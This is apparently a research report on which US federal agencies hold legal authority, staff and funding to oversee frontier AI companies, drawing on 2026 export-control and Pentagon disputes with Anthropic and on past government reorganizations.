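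In Zegart's account, President Truman wanted a foreign policy system that worked, but the Navy's opposition left the Joint Chiefs of Staff with an ineffective design that lasted nearly forty years. The CIA began without the legal authority to do its assigned job because the Navy, War, State and Justice departments all wanted to protect their own intelligence units. The National Security Council was a by-product of political compromise, but it was the only one of the three to overcome its bad start, because later presidents used loopholes in the National Security Act of 1947 to reinvent its staff.

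If she is right, a new AI agency would get an impressive title but little authority over the NSA or the Pentagon, and important decisions would gradually move to White House staff. The prediction would be wrong if, within a year of a major AI incident, a new body took over either the NSA's classified judgments about covered frontier models or BIS's export licensing.

Zegart's three bodies all took shape in the same few years, so they can't show how often rivals fail to hold a new agency back. Later events point both ways. The limited role that Congress gave the director of national intelligence in 2004 largely fits her account. But in 2002 the Treasury lost the Customs Service to Homeland Security, and the Agriculture Department lost its animal disease laboratory on Plum Island. According to *The Homeland Security Hash* in The Wilson Quarterly, the White House had decided that only the biggest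 possible merger would do, and it gave the design to five aides chosen more for loyalty than for knowledge of reorganization.

A determined president could apparently take a customs bureau from a cabinet department that wanted to keep it, but the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security still left out the FBI and the CIA. This suggests that the NSA is much more likely than CAISI to keep its role in AI.

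### What happens to the agency that absorbs the work

Bush at first opposed a homeland security department, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had in mind. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast 2006) tries to explain the reversal by combining a history of the bill with a theory of why politicians reorganize. It argues that Bush wanted to avoid losing a major fight in Congress. Its main claim is that he wanted such a large merger partly to advance domestic goals unrelated to terrorism.

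Bush pledged that the merger creating the Department of Homeland Security would not require additional money. An agency with new security duties and the same budget has to cut its older work, including regulation that an administration might find embarrassing to attack openly. The White House considered adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration to the department, which Cohen and colleagues thought made little sense on security grounds alone. They left it to historians to decide how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned to weaken the older work.

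The Coast Guard is their best example. In *Running Aground* (2007), Cuéllar reported that the hours its boats and aircraft spent on marine safety fell by 43 percent, and the hours on environmental protection by 64 percent, in the year to March 2003. Its spending on environmental protection dropped from more than $250 million a year to less than $150 million between 2001 and 2005. A bipartisan group of legislators had expected such cuts and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the new Department of Homeland Security. When they failed, Congress wrote protections for the Coast Guard's older duties into the law, but these did not prevent the cuts.

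The timing fits the theory poorly, because most of that fall in hours happened before the Coast Guard had finished moving. The attacks and the new priorities that followed must have caused much of it, and the merger can only have made it harder to reverse. The fall seems to have lasted in some form. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) describes a service still in Homeland Security and still trading one mission off against another.

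*The Political Economy of FEMA*, a study of disaster aid, better supports the claim that mergers shift control toward the president. It compares disaster declarations and spending before and after FEMA joined Homeland Security. After the move, states with members on FEMA's oversight committees no longer received more disaster money, but states politically important to the president still received more disaster declarations.

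This research predicts that whichever agency takes over AI oversight will get the duties before the money, and will divert resources from its other work to carry them out. CISA might cut its help for hospitals and local governments, for example, and NIST might cut its ordinary measurement research. The Treasury's unfunded clearinghouse for software flaws already fits this pattern. The prediction fails if Congress provides money along with the mandate, roughly as it did with the TSA. The Coast Guard's experience also suggests that a security department would concentrate on hacking and weapons and give much less attention to problems such as chatbots that harm children.

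### Whether separating promotion from safety helps

Reformers usually want to take safety oversight away from any agency that also promotes the industry, as Salazar did after Deepwater Horizon. Japan's nuclear regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and within about five months of the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, the government had announced that a new agency under the Environment Ministry would take over.

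Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that later became a book, tested the idea behind these reforms by comparing 144 agencies. He used scores that the Bush White House's budget office gave nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008, keeping only the part that measured whether programs had achieved their goals. Agencies that combined regulation with other work did worse on average than those that only regulated or did not regulate at all, even after he allowed for funding, political leaning and the department each agency belonged to.

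This supports the reformers, but two further results do not. The combined agencies did equally badly at regulation and at their other work, so they were not simply sacrificing safety to please industry. The usual explanation, that conflicting goals leave employees unsure what they are supposed to achieve, accounted for only part of the performance gap. Carrigan's own explanation is that regulation and the other work often depend on each other even when their goals conflict. Separating regulators from promoters can avoid confusion, but the two groups then stop sharing what they know, whether they work in one agency or two. Carrigan therefore concludes that a combined agency can still do better than two separate ones, although combined agencies score worse on average.

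He then applied this to the Minerals Management Service. Its royalty collectors had worked so separately from its offshore staff that their mission could hardly have compromised drilling safety. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, because Interior had put them in one bureau in 1982 after two separate bureaus failed to coordinate. But Carrigan thinks the service favored drilling over safety mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's post based on an interview with Chris Oynes, the former head of the service's Gulf office, similarly argues that the service was doing what members of Congress from the region expected. Oynes had an obvious interest in that account, but Carrigan's history of budgets and hearings supports it.

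Carrigan's statistics are limited because officials in one administration awarded the scores, which measure routine performance rather than disasters. More importantly, he compared different agencies and did not follow any through a split, so his figures can't show what a split would do. His case against splitting rests mostly on the theory and on one bureau's history. He did warn of a cycle in which governments create combined regulators, split them and later recombine them. Interior's decision in July 2026 to reunite leasing and safety fits this pattern.

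Commerce combines the two roles, and so does CAISSI within it. By Carrigan's reasoning, the case for keeping them together depends on how much they help each other. In principle they should help a great deal, because CAISSI needs companies to volunteer their models for testing, which they are more likely to do for a friendly department, and BIS needs the test results to know which models to restrict. But if the two offices barely work together, as the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic suggests, separating them would do less harm than Carrigan's theory implies.

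The same episode also suggests that separating promotion from regulation wouldn't help much. Commerce halted an American company's models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agency that promotes an industry can't regulate it. It softened its position only after Bessent and Wiles intervened. An AI safety agency outside Commerce would face the same White House pressure, and since the Slaughter ruling its leaders would have no more protection from dismissal than Lutnick has.

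After a major AI incident, politicians may well move safety testing from Commerce to a separate agency, especially if Commerce had praised or cleared the model involved, but the move would probably change few decisions. This prediction would be wrong if the separate agency blocked or delayed a model that the President wanted released and the agency's head kept the job.

Congress could also leave both roles where they are, as it did with the Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis. Critics said that setting monetary policy, its main job, had distracted the Fed from supervising banks. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, replied that no other institution knew the banks as well. Congress left supervision with the Fed, created a vice chairman to take charge of it, and moved only consumer protection to a new bureau. The equivalent at Commerce would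 be a Senate-confirmed official for AI safety, with authority over both the testers and the licensing office. But Congress thought the Fed's expertise would be hard to replace, and the Fed had two famous chairmen to defend it, whereas CAISSI has struggled to keep a director.

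## What each agency can already order an AI company to do

Building a new agency takes months or years, so the first orders after an AI disaster would come from officials using existing laws. Congress wrote none of those laws with frontier AI in mind. They cover exports, military purchasing, nuclear secrets, government networks, consumer protection and foreign economic threats, and an official who wants to control an AI company has to justify the order under one of them. The Trump administration did this twice with Anthropic in 2026, once under export law and once under purchasing law.

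### Commerce: a license rule that works as an off switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the commerce secretary require a license to export civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS issues the licenses under the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick gave two legal grounds in his June letter to Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section 4817 power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*,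 2026).

Neither provision contains a power to switch off a model. A license requirement for foreigners had that effect anyway, in five steps:

1. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
2. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A graduate student in Ohio on a visa counts.
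3. An is-informed letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a rule would need.
4. Lutnick's letter demanded a license for every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Commerce allowed Anthropic 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).
5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it could not cut off foreigners alone. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

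This would work against almost any online AI service, because few companies check their customers' citizenship. A company that did check could keep selling a restricted model to Americans, so the power is weaker than it looked in June.

The secretary can also send is-informed letters without the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the government's voluntary testing. That remark puts some pressure on companies to treat the testing as mandatory.

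Kessler named CAISI as the office that assesses models for Commerce, but its role is only advisory, and it cannot make a company hand over a model.

A license rule directly covers two of the five forms of control, because BIS can halt a model by requiring a license and approve a release by granting one. BIS can also attach conditions to a license, so in principle Lutnick could have made approval depend on further tests or an audit. The regulations do not cover published software, so Commerce cannot control a model like GLM-5.2 with a license rule once anyone can download it. It also cannot use one to control a model that a company's American staff use only inside the company.

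### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order depended on the idea that a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, sets out the main objection. A deemed export is a "release" of technology or source code, and a customer who asks a model a question never sees its code, architecture or weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training). BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

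Mayer Brown found more evidence against it in Commerce's own opinions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and they were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Members would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power, though Congress sometimes restates a power to remove doubt.

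Commerce could plausibly reply that access to a model may gradually give away its technology. A rival laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But BIS lets companies share ordinary compiled software with foreigners inside the country even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code, so it is hard to explain why the chance of distillation should count for more.

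The other reply is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised this theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). It would support a control on particular dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Under this theory, a blanket ban would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

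The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, but they stay on the company's servers, so a control limited to them would not affect customers. It would restrict the foreign engineers who work with the weights directly, and the company might need some of them to fix the fault.

The scale of the order was also new. BIS has normally sent is-informed letters about particular foreign buyers, for example to block chip sales to China, and often as a first step toward a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, under a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries. Another problem is that Section 4817 provides for several agencies to identify the technologies that need controls, with public comment, whereas Kessler said that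 no interagency review preceded the letter.

On these arguments, Commerce has a weak claim over foreign customers and a much stronger one over foreign staff with access to the weights. Rozenshtein more generously called the order at least facially plausible. His view deserves some weight because he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

No court has decided the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported its lawyers' argument that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export control law and the emergency economic powers law. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, and Legion dropped the suit. Its lawyers still maintained that any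 company building on American AI faces the same threat, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The models were offline for 18 days, which is less time than most lawsuits need to reach a first ruling. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the export control law from the statute that companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency action, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce could therefore probably repeat a short halt after a disaster even if its legal theory is wrong. A permanent regime based on the same theory would give the courts time to rule.

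### Defense: refusing to buy and forcing a sale

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. The company had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth told its representatives that if it held out, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the exchange in her ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security while the second treated it as essential.

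The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies accept defense contracts and fill them before their other work. Its definition of national defense includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a serious AI disaster would qualify. An administration could, for example, order an AI company to use its engineers or computers to help repair a damaged power grid. Of the powers in force today, this one comes closest to letting the government direct a company's AI development.

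The Defense Production Act is less useful against a company that objects to the terms. BIS regulations let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were such terms. It is also unclear whether the government could demand a product the company does not make, such as a model retrained without its safeguards. Hegseth never tested either point. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

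The Defense Department would share this power with the Commerce Department. A 2012 executive order from President Obama authorized the commerce secretary to set priorities for most industrial goods and services. The Pentagon places its priority orders through a system that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act on AI developers once. In October 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering provisions to require companies with the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting requirement is the closest the government has come to imposing a duty on every frontier developer, and a president could restore it quickly while the act remains in force.

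Hegseth carried out his other threat. He designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

He first used section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, meaning those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. The secretary can use it only when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before acting, the secretary must consult the department's procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

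Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the law concerns covert acts, and that Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic also could not alter Claude once the military had installed it. Lin found that Hegseth had skipped the required analysis of milder measures, and that he and Trump had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing them.

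The ruling also limits how far a designation reaches. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this. They told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin blocked both Hegseth's order and Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

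The second law, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It applies more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. A company has 60 days to file a challenge, which goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

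The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to restrictions in Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. It rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

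Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

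The two decisions can both stand, because one law requires a hostile actor and the other does not. The appeals court majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, according to Yang (2026) in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But the courts also differed in how much they deferred to the executive branch. Lin examined the Pentagon's four-page justification closely and found little to support it. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the country was at war, and in September it left the balancing of risks to the President and the defense secretary. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

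The September ruling matters more for a future shock because it gives a defense secretary a tested way to punish an AI company that limits the military's use of its models. Judges would probably be at least as deferential just after an attack. But the punishment is only the loss of the government's business. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), yet it kept selling Claude to the public. The designation uses none of the five forms of control.

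### Energy, Homeland Security and the NSA: secrets and networks

The Energy Department has one power stronger than any at Commerce, but it covers a very narrow field. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. This includes information that private citizens work out for themselves, so lawyers call it "born secret." The government can prosecute people who disclose it with reason to believe that doing so will harm the country, and can ask a court to stop them. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The Justice Department dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

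If a model explained to users how to build a warhead, the energy secretary could say that its answers contained restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act, and the Justice Department could ask a judge to order the company to stop the disclosures. No administration has publicly tried this with an AI company, and a judge would have to decide whether weights can "contain" a secret that the model only sometimes produces. The act does not cover hacking, engineered viruses or a model that escapes its developer's control. To use it to govern AI in general, the Energy Department would have to show that the information inside every frontier model is nuclear information, which is untrue.

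The department can also stop using an AI company's products, as any customer can. When Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, the department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used them and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

CISA issues binding directives to civilian agencies under section 3553 of Title 44, a federal computer security law that gives the power to the homeland security secretary and allows emergency directives when a threat is urgent. In 2017, the department ordered agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. CISA could likewise order agencies to remove an AI model that was leaking data or attacking networks, and they would stop using it within days or weeks. The directives do not bind the AI company, its private customers, state governments, the military or the intelligence agencies.

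The 2018 supply-chain act also lets the homeland security secretary order civilian agencies to exclude a supplier when an interagency council recommends it. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence can do the same for the systems they oversee. Clayton therefore has a small statutory power over AI suppliers, apart from his job at the White House task force.

The NSA's position is similar to CISA's, but on the classified side. Its director is responsible for securing national security systems across the government, and in January 2022 Biden authorized the director to issue binding directives to the agencies that run them. Such a directive affects an AI company only through the agencies that are its customers. The director now also designates covered frontier models, but that role adds no power to compel AI companies.

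### The FTC and the President's emergency powers

The FTC's law has the widest reach because it applies to most US businesses. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commission can bring its own case or ask a court for an injunction, and it can demand information from companies without accusing them of anything.

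The FTC has already used some of its powers on AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models and algorithms it had trained on users' pictures.

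FTC settlements often require a company to pay for independent assessments for up to 20 years, so the FTC is the closest thing the government has to an agency that can impose audits. It might also be able to enforce some of the promises companies have made to the White House. If a developer falsely told the public that outsiders had audited its safety controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

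The FTC's powers are slow and work one company at a time. The commission needs evidence of harm or deception, and a case can take years if the company fights it. The law is poorly suited to a model that helps a foreign army, or to a warning that a future model might be dangerous. The FTC is best placed to act after an incident that harms many ordinary users of a product.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in Title 50, is faster. It lets the President declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Treasury usually writes and enforces the rules, which have already barred American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. The act is therefore a better precedent than export law for cutting off remote access to a model.

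Congress amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to protect the exchange of "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Federal judges relied partly on that protection in 2020 when they stopped Trump from using the act to ban TikTok. Trump's 2019 emergency order on communications technology is another possible basis, but it deals with foreign products coming into the country, not American ones going out. The act also requires a foreign threat, so it would not cover a purely domestic accident, such as an American company's model crippling American hospitals.

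### What would need a new law

No agency can require all companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model to Americans. Commerce comes closest. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control for models above some technical threshold, using a category it keeps for newly sensitive technologies. That would replace private letters with a common standard, but it would still be an export rule, subject to the same dispute over remote access. Just Security warned that Commerce may have only one-off private orders available unless the government considers broader AI safety regulations.

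Officials also cannot require all developers to submit to testing or audits before release. They cannot stop a company from training a model or from running one internally with American staff. If CAISI found a model extremely dangerous, its only legal option for keeping the model from American customers would be to persuade BIS to stretch export law again.

An agency also cannot take over an AI company. The parts of the Defense Production Act that let the government seize property expired in 1953. In 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

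Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wanted to switch models on and off, Congress would have to create a licensing system with clear standards and a defined process. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar request that the government be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against favoritism. Kessler told the House that he expected more rules on model releases, but that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) called the existing tools blunt because officials have no proportionate remedy when they find a problem.

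| Agency | Power | Trigger | Form of control | Who decides | Main limits | Use on an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817; is-informed letters | Emerging technology essential to national security; risk of foreign military use | Halt; approval of releases; tests or audits as license conditions | Commerce secretary | Foreign persons only; not published models; remote access in dispute | Anthropic, June 2026 |
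| Commerce (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreements | Company's consent | Testing | Company | Cannot compel anyone | Tests of several companies' models |
| Defense, with Commerce | Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4501 onward | National defense, including emergencies | Partial direction of work; reporting | President, through both departments | Needs renewal by Congress; supplier may insist on its regular terms | Reporting duty, 2023 to 2025; threat to Anthropic, February 2026 |
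| Defense | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Risk of sabotage by an adversary | None; loss of contracts | Defense secretary | National security systems only | Anthropic; judge struck it down, August 2026 |
| Defense | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Risk of sabotage or manipulation by any person | None; loss of contracts | Defense secretary | Government purchasing only | Anthropic; appeals court upheld it, September 2026 |
| Energy | Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2011 onward | Disclosure of nuclear weapons information | Halt, through a court | Energy and Justice departments | Nuclear information only | None public |
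| Homeland Security (CISA) | Binding directives, 44 U.S.C. 3553 | Threat to civilian federal networks | None; removal from agencies | Homeland security secretary | Binds civilian agencies, not companies | None public |
| NSA | Directives on national security systems | Threat to those systems | None; removal from agencies | NSA director | Binds agencies, not companies | None public |
| FTC | FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. 45 and 46 | Unfair or deceptive practices | Audits; deletion of models | Commission and courts | Consumer harm; one case at a time | Information demands to OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
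| President, usually through Treasury | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 50 U.S.C. 1701 onward | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Halt | President | Foreign interests; protection for informational materials | None against a US frontier developer |

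## Staff, money and technical skill in each agency

An agency can halt a model with little more than a letter, as Lutnick showed in June 2026. But to decide whether a company's next model is safe, it needs people who can test the model, computers to run the tests and, if the danger involves weapons or foreign spies, staff with security clearances working in secure buildings. No agency has enough of all three. CAISI's staff know frontier models well but number only a few dozen. The Energy and Defense departments have far more money, but they have spent it mostly on using AI or building scientific models.

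### Why the figures for CAISSI's budget differ

An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, and the British budget at almost six times as much. These figures imply a British budget of about $80 million and almost $90 million respectively, so the two sources roughly agree about Britain's AI Security Institute but disagree about what to count on the American side.

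Congress appropriated the $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The other $5 million in Transformer's figure comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to update their computer systems. The fund lent the center $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also counts the loan but notes that its purpose was narrower than the center's present work. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, so the Associated Press figure better reflects what CAISI has now.

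Other published figures measure different things. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts CAISI's funding at less than a tenth of its British counterpart's. This compares total government commitments so far, $30 million for the American center and over $330 million for the British one. The $55 million in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which a group of House members sent to the appropriations committee, covers all of NIST's AI research, including CAISI's $10 million.

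For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for $27 million, an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million (NIST, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a total of $28 million, probably because it counts an inflation adjustment as part of the increase. The money would pay for 34 new posts, 29 of them technical, including two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

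NIST asked to expand only its AI program, and proposed cutting quantum research by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent. Excluding congressional earmarks, NIST's budget would fall from $1.18 billion to $854 million. CAISI would therefore grow while NIST as a whole shrank, and NIST would have fewer biologists and measurement projects to draw on if an AI incident involved a biological weapon.

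Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored a bill to write the center into law, thinks even $27 million is far too little. At a House hearing in July 2026, he said the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it could use more money but did not endorse a figure. Obernolte had already withdrawn an amendment for $100 million because he thought nobody could yet know exactly how much the center would need.

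IFP reached a similar total by pricing the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center. It estimated $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for one that could do all of them. The estimates resemble the British budget partly because IFP checked them against staffing at the British institute.

Money would be the easiest shortage to fix after a major incident. IFP notes that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 percent of the account that funds its laboratories, and that Commerce has a separate fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them. A commerce secretary with the President's backing could probably multiply the center's budget before Congress passed anything.

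### CAISSI's people and its access to companies

The America First Policy Institute counted 20 to 30 full-time employees at the center. Most are computer scientists, engineers and machine learning experts, and some have worked at frontier companies. Transformer reported that the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, but that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

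The center has had trouble keeping a director. Elizabeth Kelly, the first, left soon after Trump's inauguration in 2025 and later joined Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Collin Burns held the job for only four days in April 2026, and accounts differ on why. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Unnamed officials told other reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to Lutnick in August that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns used to work.

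Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July. Commerce then expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the acting director was still Arvind Raman, who also runs the rest of NIST, with about 2,500 staff.

CAISI has so few employees that losing even a handful would matter. Reuters reported in October that the administration planned to send three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which would take at least a tenth of the center's full-time staff.

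CAISI's best asset is its access to unreleased models. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

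According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, such agreements give the center access to models before and after release, and the center shares its results with the company in confidence. The company also waives the terms of service that normally forbid jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

A company can refuse to sign an access agreement, and one that feared a halt might give the government less access just when the government most wanted it. The government has also been awkward about the agreements. Commerce removed the section describing the Google, Microsoft and xAI deals from its website in May without explanation, Transformer reported.

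CAISI also leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which could lend it expertise. The taskforce dates from November 2024, and its founding members included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members develop tests together and try to break models' safeguards.

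This partly makes up for a limit in the center's mandate, which puts it in charge of only unclassified evaluations. Another agency would have to lead any test that compared a model's hacking methods with the government's own secret ones.

### Energy: computers, clearances and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ tens of thousands of people, many with security clearances, and have buildings designed to protect nuclear secrets. Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not on the federal pay scale. Energy can therefore compete for AI researchers more easily than Commerce can, but few of its current staff evaluate commercial models.

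The department's nuclear weapons agency also began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting in 2024, and the two later built a filter that detects worrying questions about nuclear weapons. Los Alamos has put OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers for classified research. Politics can easily interrupt such partnerships, as when the weapons agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic in February 2026.

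Energy's largest AI project is the Genesis Mission. Trump's order of November 24, 2025 told the energy secretary to build the project's shared system, the American Science and Security Platform, with AI agents that can plan and run experiments. FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* reported that the secretary must find the computers, choose the first data and models, and recruit industry partners, while Kratsios provides general leadership from the White House. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page, 15 agencies are participating. In December 2025, Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

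The department's biggest planned machine is Solstice, which it is building with Nvidia and Oracle. The America First Policy Institute puts its capacity at 100,000 advanced AI chips and expected it to start running in 2026. That is very large for a government computer but ordinary for the industry, where the largest cloud companies were already building data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips in 2025.

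Energy's supercomputers add little to its claim to test models or approve releases. In IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI, computing takes about 7 percent of the money, and most of the rest pays for people. The supercomputers would matter much more if a president wanted the government to train a frontier model itself. Energy would then be the obvious agency to do it, but it would still need engineers who know how to build one, and most of them work for the AI companies.

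### The NSA and the Defense Department

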